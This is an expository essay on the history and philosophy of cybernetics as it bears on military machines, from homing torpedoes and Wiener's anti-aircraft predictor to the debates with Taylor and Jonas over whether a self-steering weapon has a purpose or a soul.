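# Cybernetics and the Question of Soul in Military Machines

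## Self-steering weapons and what people meant by a machine's soul

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, and much of it grew out of weapons research during the Second World War. In 1943 Wiener, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow, argued that a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is behaving purposefully. Philosophers replied that the torpedo has no purpose at all. People have since argued about what else a war machine might have or lack, such as feelings, a conscience or the power to refuse an order. In this century the argument has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a person directing them. People often use "soul" as shorthand for whichever of these things the machine is supposed to lack.

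### Torpedoes that find their own way

Self-steering weapons are older than cybernetics. In 1912 two American inventors, Benjamin Miessner and John Hays Hammond Jr., built a three-wheeled box known as the "electric dog". Miessner's *Radiodynamics* (1916) describes two lenses at the front that let light in to two selenium cells, whose electrical resistance changes with brightness. Light on either cell started the driving motor. If only one cell was lit, an electromagnet turned the rear wheel until the other was lit too. When both cells were equally lit, the box ran straight ahead. It would follow a hand-held lamp around a room at about three feet per second, and Miessner compared it to a moth flying at a flame.

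The inventors fitted the same apparatus to Hammond's radio-controlled torpedo for military use, so that an enemy who turned a searchlight on the torpedo would draw it towards the light. Miessner expected later versions to steer by sound, and looked forward to a real "dog of war", a machine "without fear, without heart", whose one purpose would be to overtake and kill whatever came within range "at the will of its master".

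Electronics good enough to guide a homing torpedo arrived in the 1930s. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of wartime homing torpedoes, dates the German programme to the mid-1930s and the American one to December 1941. Seventeen months later an American aircraft sank a U-boat with the new Mk 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, which went on to sink 37 submarines.

The Mk 24 carried four hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle, at the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body blocked sound from the far side, so a submarine to the right produced a stronger signal on the right. The circuits subtracted one side's signal from the other's and turned the rudder towards the stronger side, by an angle proportional to the difference. As the torpedo came round, the signals evened out and the rudder straightened. If the submarine then turned away, the difference returned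 and the circuits turned the rudder again.

This is negative feedback, in which a system uses the gap between its present state and its goal to reduce that gap. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room this way. Engineers call a machine that corrects its own course this way a servomechanism. The principle was old by the 1940s, and Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to the governors on nineteenth-century steam engines. Wiener formed "cybernetics" from the Greek word for steersman. In a passage that MIT Libraries (2011) reproduced, he called ships' steering engines one of the earliest and best developed feedback mechanisms.

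A loop of this kind responds to very little. The Mk 24 steered towards noise and could not distinguish a German submarine from a British ship. Its designers therefore made the homing cut out above a depth of about forty feet, and Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when working with their own surface ships. Even so, according to the Naval Submarine League, one torpedo chased HMS *Biter*.

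### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener's own war work was on a different machine, a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take twenty seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the bomber would be. The predictors then in service assumed that it would keep flying straight. In September 1940, with German air raids on Britain at their height, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and Bigelow soon joined him as engineer. They hoped to build a device that would find regularities in the last few seconds of an aircraft's track and use them to work out where the aircraft would probably be when the shell arrived.

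The final report, Wiener (1942), *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, explains how. Wiener first tried circuits that came as close as possible to perfect anticipation. They predicted straight flight very well and overshot enormously whenever the plane changed course. Accuracy had to be traded against stability, and Wiener settled the trade by looking for the formula that made the average squared distance between the predicted and the actual position as small as possible. With positions taken once a second, the forecast for twenty seconds ahead was a weighted sum of the latest eleven:

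predicted x(n+20) = w₀·x(n) + w₁·x(n−1) + … + w₁₀·x(n−10)

The weights came from the track's autocorrelation, which measures how closely a quantity's value at one moment is related to its value some seconds earlier. Squared distance could be handled mathematically, but Wiener admitted that it suits gunnery badly, since a shell that bursts a hundred yards away is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away.

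Bigelow built a rig to produce tracks for early trials. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall while a person tried to follow it with a second spot. The control had a misleading feel and set the second spot's speed instead of its position, so nobody could follow accurately. The operator's wandering track stood in for an aeroplane's, and a circuit tuned on earlier runs predicted it well.

Real aircraft were harder to predict. Wiener tested his method on records of two flights from Camp Davis in North Carolina and compared it with a much simpler method, which drew a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds ago to its current position and extended it for another twenty seconds. He counted any burst within forty yards as a hit. On the flight that had supplied the statistics, Wiener's method scored 43 hits and the straight line 41. On the other flight, his method scored 48 and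 the straight line 53. A fuller version the next month scored 72 over both flights, against 77 for the straight line. Wiener concluded that the method brought no practical improvement. He thought it would almost certainly do better over much shorter times, but at short range quick-firing light guns were already effective without elaborate instruments. The sponsoring committee agreed about the result but still judged the study worthwhile because it expected the general theory to find other uses.

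The best-known account of how a failed gunsight led to a theory of mind comes from the historian of science Peter Galison, who gives it in an interview, Najafi and Galison (2003), *The Ontology of the Enemy*. The gunner could not see or question the enemy pilot. The radar showed only the combined movement of pilot and plane, and Wiener treated the pair as a single servomechanism. If the plane rocked from side to side, it made no difference whether the cause was its design, the pilot's hand or the wind. Wiener analysed the gunner in the same way, since he too had delays and habits. Galison says the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, but officials who saw it found it uncanny because, within those seconds, it seemed to anticipate what a person meant to do. This work led Wiener to think that intention might be nothing more than self-correcting motion towards a goal.

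This is a persuasive account of what impressed Wiener, but the predictor is weak evidence about pilots. Wiener attributed its failure mainly to the chance that the plane would change its flight, "whether voluntary or involuntary", during the twenty seconds that the shell was in the air. In January 1943 he told his sponsor that planes taking deliberate evasive action at height curved too sharply for prediction to be worth attempting. So the method suited a pilot who was trying to fly straight, but it had little basis for a forecast once the pilot decided to do something else. Nor does the failure prove that there was a hidden mind in the cockpit, since a gust of wind would have spoiled the forecast just as thoroughly.

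### Four questions in one word

Miessner's imagined dog of war had a purpose and a master, but no fear and no heart. Someone who asks whether such a machine has a soul could be asking about any of these.

People who ask whether a machine has a soul may want to know whether it has purposes. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) attributed purpose to any machine that feedback directs towards a goal. Philosophers objected that the goal belongs to whoever built or launched the machine.

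People who ask whether a self-steering weapon has a soul may want to know whether it feels anything, such as fear, pity, hatred or pain. An engineer could describe the steering circuit of the Mk 24 completely without answering that question, though most people would say it feels nothing. The answer is less obvious for more complicated machines.

Or the question may be whether the machine can judge and refuse. Conscience here means the capacity to judge one's own acts right or wrong and to be moved by that judgement. A jammed gun does not fire, and neither does a robot whose software blocks the shot, but calling either a refusal takes further argument.

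Another question is responsibility, or whether it makes sense to blame the machine, punish it or demand an explanation from it. Philosophers call a being a "moral agent" if it can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does.

Purpose, feeling, conscience and responsibility do not always occur together. A dog feels fear and chases things, but no modern court would try it for murder. A small child can feel and can refuse, but adults do not hold the child responsible for a death. The law fines companies, though nobody supposes that a company feels pain. Showing that a torpedo has a purpose therefore does not establish that it has a conscience, and a robot's lack of feeling is not enough to prove that it cannot follow the rules of war.

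"Soul" also has a separate religious sense. In much religious teaching, the soul is immortal and given by God. In the figurative sense, the word means inner life and conscience, as when a critic calls drones soulless. A believer may hold that a newborn baby has an immortal soul although the baby cannot yet judge or refuse anything, and an atheist who thinks nobody has an immortal soul can still sincerely call a weapon soulless. Wiener wrote a short book about the religious questions, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. In scientific work, though, he wanted to avoid the word. He thought "soul", like "life", begged the question, and preferred to say only that machines and living things both maintain local order while the world around them becomes more disordered.

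What strikes people as soul-like has also changed over time. Grieco and Zanzarella (2025), in *The Uncanny and the Historical Boundaries of Human-Machine Intelligence*, compare Wiener's predictors with the musical automata of the eighteenth century. Audiences admired the automata, but the predictors disturbed people, they argue, because people in wartime associated anticipating, adapting and pursuing a goal with human agency. They conclude that cultures define intelligence and autonomy differently in different periods. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a machine is uncannily alive, but it does much less to settle whether a given machine can suffer, which does not obviously depend on the period.

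### Autonomous weapons and drones

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely flown drone is different because a person elsewhere watches through its cameras and decides when to fire. The same goes for armed robots on the ground. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) describes SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a gun mount that American forces used for patrols and checkpoints in the Iraq war. It had very little intelligence. A soldier steered it by radio or fibre-optic cable and could see through its cameras whether a man three hundred metres away had his weapon's safety catch on. That soldier could feel pity, hold fire and face a court martial. If no soldier makes the decision, it is unclear who, if anyone, does these things.

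The Mk 24 falls somewhere in between. An aircrew decided that there was a submarine below and dropped the torpedo, which then homed on whatever was loud enough. The definition, read literally, nearly covers it. People worry that newer weapons may leave much more to the machine, over a wider area and a longer time, so that those who activate them may not know what they will hit. Some of these weapons exist and others are conjecture, and *Hedging a Hybrid Space of Fact and Fiction*, the opening chapter of a recent book on the subject, argues that ethical debate itself helps to create how people picture them.

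### Two periods of debate

The first period runs from the 1940s to the 1970s. Asaro notes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that historians often date the field's birth to 1943, when the paper on purpose appeared, along with one by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on the logic of nerve cells. After the war Wiener refused further military work, and in 1948 he published *Cybernetics*. The Soviet press denounced him as a charlatan in 1950, and a 1954 Soviet dictionary of philosophy still called cybernetics a reactionary pseudo-science. Peters (2008) recounts in *Betrothal and Betrayal* that in 1955 three scholars with strong military connections helped to rehabilitate it in the leading Soviet philosophy journal. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned that machines can surpass the people who design them. By 1961 feedback was so familiar to engineers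 that Wiener worried in the new preface to *Cybernetics* that the book would look commonplace.

The link between cybernetics and military machines then weakened. According to Galison, cybernetics faded fairly quickly in the United States, and the artificial intelligence research that began in the 1950s modelled the mind as reasoning with symbols, which had little to do with feedback loops. The armed forces also had little enthusiasm for robots. Singer describes an American reconnaissance drone that flew 3,435 missions in the Vietnam years but left little public record of how well it performed. Another programme, Aquila, had cost over a billion dollars by 1987 and produced only a few prototypes.

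The second period began in the 2000s, when military robots came into wide use. The force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no ground robots. By the end of 2004 there were 150, and by the end of 2008 about 12,000, nearly all of them unarmed or under remote control. Lawyers, philosophers and roboticists began asking what would happen if such machines operated without remote control, and the argument has continued into 2026.

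Few of them started from Wiener. When a recent argument resembles one from the 1940s or 1950s, its author has usually reached it through the laws of war or military ethics. There are exceptions. *Intelligent machines and warfare*, by Roberto Cordeschi and Guglielmo Tamburrini, starts with the self-directing torpedoes of the First World War, moves to Wiener's objections to learning machines in weapons, and extends those objections to modern machine learning. Peter Asaro, who wrote the history of cybernetics mentioned above, has also written on autonomous weapons.

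## The cybernetic view that purpose is a kind of behaviour

Wiener reached the idea of purpose as self-correction through his failed predictor, and Rosenblueth through physiology. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, Rosenblueth had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body keeps its temperature and blood pressure steady. In January 1943, Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow published a seven-page paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics" in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*.

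In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to classify behaviour and make purpose scientifically respectable again. Most scientists had given up on teleology, which means explaining things by their ends.

### Sorting behaviour from the outside

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" begins by ignoring whatever is inside the object under study. It defines output as any change the object makes in its surroundings, input as any outside event that modifies the object, and behaviour as any change in the object in relation to its surroundings. Even a thrown stone behaves in this sense, so the paper narrows the class by a series of divisions.

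"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive by the source of its energy. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy itself, as a torpedo does when it runs on its own battery. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, though less obviously, because it steers by using energy that stays in the air around it.

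Active behaviour can be purposeful or purposeless. An act is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A homing torpedo's goal is contact with a ship.

Some purposeful behaviour runs without feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that a nerve impulse probably could not travel from the snake's eye to its brain and then its muscles in time to alter the strike. Other animals and machines receive signals from the goal throughout the action and adjust to them. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological" to mean only behaviour controlled in this way, by negative feedback.

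Feedback can work with or without prediction. An amoeba moves towards the current position of the source it is reacting to, without predicting where the source will be. A bloodhound following a trail doesn't predict either, because it can judge distance from the strength of a scent but gets no information about time. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. This is first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

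The Mk 24 torpedo belongs with the amoeba and the bloodhound, since it turned towards wherever the noise was. Anti-aircraft fire, the problem Wiener worked on, belongs with throwing a stone at a moving target, since both require prediction. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suspected that the nervous system of a rat or a dog could not manage prediction of the third or fourth order, and that this limit might partly explain the gap between human beings and other mammals.

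They recognised that they had imposed these divisions on nature. Each division picked out one feature that interested them and left everything else in a loosely defined group, and they listed other divisions that would have served. They preferred theirs because it applied to both machines and animals. They agreed that the two are very different inside. A nerve fibre conducts about a thousand impulses a second, while an electrical machine can easily manage a million. But the eye has more than 120 million receptors working side by side, while a television receiver of the time scanned its picture point by point. They wrote that "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat," but an engineer who set out to build a robot animal in 1943 would have used metal and vacuum tubes, and its learning and memory would have been rudimentary.

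### The gun, the clock and the torpedo

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the common view that all machines are purposeful because someone builds each of them for something. A roulette wheel is designed to produce aimless results. A clock has a use and moves in an orderly way, but its hands are not travelling towards any final condition. A gun also has a use, but hitting something is not part of how it works, and it fires just as well when the person holding it shoots at random. By contrast, they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

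In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) described the contrast in terms of the messages machines receive. The figures that dance on a music box receive messages only from the machinery beneath them. He called them blind, deaf and dumb, and they cannot vary their dance. He was willing to say that guided missiles, proximity fuses and the automatic doors at Pennsylvania Station in New York have sense organs, because outside events change what they do next.

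The best thing about this argument is that it relies on differences between the machines themselves, so nobody needs to know who made them or what their owners had in mind. Suppose a stranger finds a clock and a homing torpedo on a beach. If the clock is an hour slow, it will stay an hour slow, but if the stranger puts the torpedo in the water and moves a noisy engine about, the torpedo will turn to follow it from whatever direction it starts.

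The definition of purpose is weak because the phrase "may be interpreted" leaves much to the interpreter. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that it was vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because they thought the idea of purpose came from something real, our awareness of acting voluntarily. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract. Physiologists could produce movements by stimulating the motor areas of the brain, but in the view of Rosenblueth and colleagues this activated only the outgoing nerves, not a purpose. The idea of purpose therefore comes from awareness, though the definition does not require it. The torpedo shows the same outward pattern, reaching a fixed goal by varying its movements, but the paper offers no evidence that it shares the awareness.

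The paper also holds that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, yet it describes a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. The snake's strike perhaps belongs in that class because the snake saw the frog before it struck. But then a gun that a soldier has carefully aimed looks rather like the snake, and is excluded only because the soldier did the looking.

The other obstacle was the complaint that teleology puts the cause after the effect, as though a future collision could turn a rudder now. A homing torpedo can seek its target without this reversal. Noise reaching its hydrophones moves the rudder, and the turn changes the noise that reaches them next. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes this as present causes having present effects in a circle of causation. The 1943 paper leaves causation aside and claims only that a machine can be both teleological and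 wholly deterministic.

By the 1943 standard, any domestic boiler with a thermostat has a purpose. So did a furnace by the inventor Cornelis Drebbel that would hold its fire at any desired heat, according to a 1624 letter quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. A reader may take these examples as proof that the definition is wrong, or equally as a reminder that "purpose" means very little in the 1943 paper and that little follows from applying the word to a weapon.

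### When the correction is too strong

A simple calculation shows what negative feedback does. Suppose a torpedo is pointing 20 degrees away from its target, and that at each step the steering takes out a fixed fraction k of the error. Then

next error = (1 − k) × last error

and after n steps the error is 20 × (1 − k)ⁿ degrees. A minus sign means that the torpedo is now pointing to the other side of the target.

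| k | Error after one, two and three steps (degrees) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 20, 20 | No correction |
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | The torpedo comes smoothly onto its target |
| 1.5 | −10, 5, −2.5 | It swings past each time but settles |
| 2 | −20, 20, −20 | It swings from side to side for ever |
| 2.2 | −24, 28.8, −34.6 | The swings widen and it misses |
| −0.2 | 24, 28.8, 34.6 | Positive feedback: it turns further and further away |

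If each correction is k times the error, the error shrinks towards zero only when k is between 0 and 2. When k is 2.2, the steering always turns the torpedo towards the target, but the torpedo still misses because each correction is more than twice the error and leaves a larger error on the opposite side.

No engineer would choose such a value, but in a real machine the trouble often comes from delay. By the time the rudder responds to a reading, the torpedo may already have swung back, so the correction pushes it further in the direction it is already moving. The 1943 paper describes this effect when it warns that badly damped feedback can turn positive at certain frequencies. Its example is a machine that chases a moving light, much like Miessner's electric dog. The machine overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots the other way and finally misses the light altogether.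 Wiener later gave the example of a heavy gun whose grease may be warm, frozen or full of sand. A feedback device measures how far the gun lags behind its commanded position and gives it an extra push. If the push is too hard, the gun swings past its mark and back again, sometimes wider each time.

Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same thing in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest. But when a doctor asks the patient to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass comes nearer, until the water spills. They found the likeness so vivid that they tentatively suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

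Physiologists could test that guess, which was not true of most philosophical accounts of purpose. In the paper, it rests only on resemblance. Two systems can oscillate in the same way for different reasons, and the paper gives no measurements from any patient. The patient's case is also slightly awkward for a theory that judges purpose by outward behaviour. The water lands on the floor, yet nobody doubts that the patient meant to drink it, partly because the patient can say so. Someone who watched a torpedo with k at 2.2 swing wider and wider, without knowing its design, might well call it purposeless.

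### The reply of 1950

Seven years later the American philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the paper's criteria failed to capture what purpose is. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, without Bigelow, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed his objections to the test for purpose, the definition of behaviour, the distinction between vague and general ideas, the word "correlation" and the claim that a system can reach a final condition. They dismissed some of his points as merely verbal, and complained that he had never said what he took purpose to be. Taylor accepted that complaint and granted that they had made their position clearer, but he still thought it missed the fundamental questions.

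Rosenblueth and Wiener's best-known example is a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it.

The cybernetic view is persuasive as a claim about evidence. A man on the road cannot see into the mind of the driver coming towards him. He judges that the car is after him because it swerves when he swerves, and he would be right to jump out of the way, whoever or whatever was steering. People routinely judge strangers' intentions from their behaviour too.

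The car example is less convincing as a point about what purpose is. A stunt driver who means to brake at the last moment behaves, until that moment, exactly like a murderer. A defender of the 1943 view can answer that the two drivers are heading for different final conditions, since the stunt driver's car will stop a metre short, and that anyone who watches for long enough will see which it is. But the stunt driver had the harmless purpose from the start, before anything in the behaviour showed it. The example also assumes that the car has a "clear purpose", and the question that follows is only about how to analyse behaviour. Someone who thinks a purpose is a state of mind that lies behind behaviour can accept everything said about the car without changing their view.

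The dispute continues today. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces the twentieth-century history of the idea that artefacts get their purpose from outside while organisms seem to have their own. The 1943 paper contradicts this distinction by calling the torpedo's purpose intrinsic.

### Why Wiener avoided the word "soul"

Although purpose could come back into science as a kind of behaviour, Wiener preferred to do without the word "soul". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he called words such as "life", "purpose" and "soul" grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking. His inclusion of "purpose" is odd, since he had defended it in 1943 and 1950, and a few pages later he wrote that engineers can build purpose into machines. Perhaps he was content to use a word once he had tied it to something an observer could check.

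Wiener reasoned from how such words get their meaning. People name a group of features that usually occur together, then meet something that has only some of them. Viruses persist, multiply and organise themselves, but not in the fully developed way that plants and animals do. Biologists can define "life" to include or exclude viruses, and no further fact about viruses will settle the choice. Wiener thought that whether a machine is alive was the same sort of question, and that people could answer it as suited them. He quoted Humpty Dumpty, who pays his words extra and makes them do what he wants. One drawback of a broad definition is that if "life" covers everything that locally resists the general drift towards disorder, it also covers a number of astronomical phenomena.

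Words like "soul" and "alive" beg the question. A person who argues that a machine cannot have a purpose because it has no soul assumes the point in dispute, and so does a person who calls a machine alive to show that it matters. Wiener added that in comparing machines with organisms he did not mean that the physical, chemical and spiritual processes of life were the same in both.

This is good advice about viruses, where people can agree on the facts and disagree only about the label. It helps much less with feeling. If a machine were in pain, its pain would not depend on what people chose to call it, and avoiding the word "soul" does not settle whether it feels any. The advice also does not answer the religious objection that God gives souls to human beings and not to machines, which the British mathematician Alan Turing discussed in 1950.

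### McCulloch's ethical robots

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch went beyond purpose in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (1956) and asked how machines might come to have rules of conduct. He first read the paper in 1952 at a New York conference on science, philosophy and religion. He told his listeners that science cannot address questions of good and evil, but that scientists can watch organisms or machines making choices and try to discover the causes.

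McCulloch imagined a machine with two feedback circuits, one that makes it seek a game whenever it finds an opponent and one that makes it try to win. Nobody gives it the rules of chess. It moves almost at random, and if a move is illegal, the opponent stops playing. The machine stores which moves led to which results. Its internal settings are disrupted only when it fails, so over many games it stops making illegal moves, and later losing ones. McCulloch cited an estimate that learning to play well would take about 10¹³ bits of memory, a little over a terabyte, and thought the rest of the circuitry need be no more complicated than that of some computers that already existed.

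He compared this machine with two others that might play equally good chess. If the builders program the rules in, he called the machine "moral", like a person who has received a code from religion or tradition. If they wire the parts so that only legal moves are possible, the machine is "virtuous", like the noble savage. He called only the machine that learns the rules by playing "ethical", and he called it free because its makers have neither told it what it ought to do nor made it incapable of doing anything else.

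McCulloch uses "ethical" here in a narrow sense, for conduct that develops between associates and serves the ends their association creates. Neither machine can play a game alone, and the rules keep the other machine playing. Each must treat the other as something with aims, even if it uses the other only to achieve its own. McCulloch admitted that this falls short of Kant's Categorical Imperative, which forbids using people merely as means, but thought it might be enough for "an ethic of enlightened selfishness".

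McCulloch said such a machine would conclude that nobody may move two pieces at once, a rule that would fail the first time an opponent castled. It could be more or less confident of a rule, but never certain. If its opponent cheated consistently, it would treat the cheating as part of the game. He warned against applying the model to more than two players, because any two of three can combine against the third. He also doubted that conflicts between goods always have a solution. He reported that hungry, sexually deprived male rats prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. Six nerve cells are enough to give a creature circular preferences like these, which leave it without a highest good.

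McCulloch did not apply any of this to weapons, and it would work poorly for them. His machine learns fair play because an opponent who has had enough can leave. People under attack usually cannot, and a weapon that kills an enemy unlawfully gets no signal from the victim that it has broken a rule. If both armies commit the same abuses, a machine that learns from what they do will learn the abuses. Even in chess, the machine can judge an illegal move wrong only because the move deprives it of a game, so it lacks a conscience as most people understand one.

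### A purpose without responsibility

The 1943 paper attributes goals to snakes, frogs and cats as well as to torpedoes. It does not discuss blame, and nothing in it implies that a torpedo is responsible for the ship it sinks. Its boldest general claim is that scientists had so far found no qualitative difference between organisms and machines that would require them to study the two by different methods.

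By the early 1950s Wiener was prepared to go further about purpose, and he called an idea of the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby one of the great philosophical contributions of the day. Ashby had pointed out that a machine with a haphazard structure will pass quickly through its unstable states and linger in its stable ones. After a while it will look purposeful although nobody gave it a purpose, much as natural selection makes living things look designed. If Wiener was right, a machine's purpose need not always come from its maker. Even so, settling into a goal this way would not make a machine able to ask whether the goal was a decent one.

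The homing torpedo had no circuit to correct its choice of which noise to follow, and when one chased HMS *Biter*, its steering was working as designed.

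## The reply that a weapon serves a purpose but has none

By the definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave in 1943, the torpedo that chased HMS *Biter* had the purpose of reaching the ship. People in the Allied navies would have said instead that its job was to sink submarines and that it had gone after the wrong target. Even a complete description of the torpedo's hydrophones, circuits and rudder gives no reason to call *Biter* the wrong target. It was the wrong target because the designers and the aircrew wanted the torpedo to sink submarines.

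Critics of the 1943 paper thought that a weapon serves a purpose but has none of its own. A knife is used for cutting, but nobody thinks it wants to cut. Nahas traces this contrast between artefacts and organisms back to Aristotle and Kant, for whom an organism has its own purpose because it acts towards its own growth, survival and reproduction. Kant added that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others. On this view, a homing torpedo has no more purpose of its own than a knife does, however well it steers.

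### Taylor on goals that are not there

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called the 1943 paper highly original and provocative. He responded to it seven years later because cybernetics had since become famous and Wiener had described the paper as a programme for a large body of experimental work.

One of his complaints was that if "behaviour" means any change in an object in relation to its surroundings, then an object that stands still while other things move around it is behaving. A lighthouse, for example, would be behaving whenever a ship went past. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but a defender of the 1943 scheme can exclude changes that happen only in the surroundings and still count the torpedo as behaving.

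Taylor's objections about goals are harder to answer. The 1943 definition treated the goal as another object or event in the world that the behaving thing reaches. Taylor replied that people also seek things that do not exist. A knight who spends his life looking for the Holy Grail has a purpose, even though there is no Grail for him to reach. Other goals do not exist yet. A growing organism develops towards an adult form that is not in its surroundings for it to home in on.

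The obvious answer is that the knight has something inside him that stands for the Grail, perhaps a representation in his nervous system. This answer preserves his purpose but abandons the method of the 1943 paper, which began by ignoring whatever is inside the object. An observer might still work out what the knight is seeking by watching him visit chapels, question hermits and reject ordinary cups, but only if the observer already knew a good deal about people and their legends.

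A torpedo in an empty sea raises the same difficulty. The Mk 24's circuits steered it by reducing the difference between the signals on its two sides, and in a silent sea there is no difference to reduce. An observer who says that the torpedo is still looking for a submarine, or for a loud noise, is attributing to it the goal of the people who dropped it. Taylor suspected that nobody can pick out the goal of any lifeless thing without quietly bringing in human purposes.

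He also thought that if a torpedo aims at anything, it aims at destroying the ship, not simply at the ship. The steering circuit has no part in the destruction. A practice torpedo without explosive can home in exactly the same way as a live one. A defender of the 1943 view could accept this and say that the torpedo's purpose is contact and that sinking the ship is the navy's. That position is consistent, but it concedes that killing is not among the weapon's own purposes, even by the cybernetic standard.

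### Belief, desire and a collapsing chair

Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that Taylor never said what he took purpose to be, and he defined it in his rejoinder. On his account, a being acts purposefully when it desires some future state of affairs, believes that acting in a certain way will bring it about, and acts in that way. Neither the belief nor the desire has to be conscious. Taylor's example was a man whose chair collapses under him. The man believed that the chair would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

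This deals well with the knight, who wants the Grail and believes that riding on may bring him nearer to it. It excludes the torpedo only if the torpedo has no beliefs or desires, and the example of the chair makes that harder to show. If a belief can be so tacit that it appears only in how someone sits down, a cybernetician can ask why a torpedo that turns right does not tacitly believe that the noise is on the right. Taylor could reply that the man has many other beliefs about chairs and could say afterwards that he had trusted this one. That may be the real difference, but it depends partly on how much else is going on in the man, and machines vary in this too.

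Taylor made a better point in passing, that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. In the example of the pursuing car, a human driver knows whom the car is after before turning the wheel. The 1943 definition describes purpose as the man on the road would observe it, from the car's behaviour, and leaves out how the driver knows it.

Taylor also noticed that the cybernetic thesis predated cybernetics. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed virtually the same view in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples. The two sides did not disagree about how such devices work. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that critics like Taylor attacked the paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while everyone accepted the concept of feedback more or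 less on intuition.

### The pilot in the torpedo

Hans Jonas, a German Jewish philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger, went further in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). He had left Germany before the war and settled in North America in the early 1950s. According to Nahas, he had long worried about nihilism and the destructive power of technology, and probably first heard of cybernetics from Ludwig von Bertalanffy, an émigré biologist whom he met in Canada. Nahas finds Jonas's criticisms broadly in line with Taylor's, but Jonas came to them from the long German dispute between mechanism and teleology.

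Jonas did not object to the engineering. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, a draft paper on Jonas and his successors, separates the science of signals, noise and feedback, which Jonas left to specialists, from the much larger philosophical claim that the same concepts explain animals, thought and machines in the same sense. Jonas thought this claim would be enormously important if it were true, because it would give the first single account of matter and mind since Aristotelianism.

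He first objected to the word "goal". If a goal is a final condition, he argued, then death is the goal of life, since every life ends in it, and the purpose of any clock that is running down is to stop. He was pointing out that "end" can mean either a finish or an aim.

The clock example is slightly unfair to the 1943 paper's definition, under which the object must reach a final condition where it stands in a definite relation to something else. A stopped clock has no such relation. Requiring feedback also excludes the clock, because nothing in it measures how far it is from stopping and corrects the difference. Jonas was right that reaching a final condition is not enough to have a purpose, but the example does not settle whether a final condition with feedback is enough.

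The torpedo does have feedback, so Jonas looked for the part of it that aims at the target, and found none. In the Mk 24, each part, from the hydrophones to the rudder, responded to what the part before it had done, and no part aimed at the submarine. A cybernetician can accept this, because any purpose the torpedo has would belong to the whole torpedo. Sailors can aim at a ship even though none of their nerve cells does so on its own.

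To answer this, Jonas imagined a pilot inside the torpedo. The pilot could read the target's direction from instruments and move the rudder by machinery, so the torpedo's sensing and steering equipment would stay the same. Jonas thought anyone could see that the purpose now aboard was the pilot's. The pilot and the torpedo would not merge into "one purposive whole", and if he left, there would no longer be a purpose aboard.

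Next Jonas replaced the pilot with a mechanism that turns the same readings into the same rudder movements. A cybernetician might say that the purpose now belongs to this mechanism. Jonas replied that it is one more mechanical part, no better able than the rest of the torpedo to resist the general drift towards disorder. Or the cybernetician might say that the purpose belongs to the sensors, the rudder and the connection between them as a whole. But then the pilot's purpose in the manned torpedo would also have to belong to the pilot, the levers and the hull as a whole, which Jonas found absurd. He concluded that removing the pilot removes a purpose, and that the mechanism does not supply another.

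### Whether the pilot begs the question

Jonas's argument depends on what most people would say about pilots and mechanisms, and the cyberneticians were questioning those intuitions. They could say that a pilot's purpose consists in the way his eyes, brain and hands work together in a loop. Swapping him for a mechanism with the same loop would then replace one purposeful thing with another. Jonas's story of the swap doesn't refute this. He and his opponents still describe the same torpedo and disagree about whether it has a purpose of its own.

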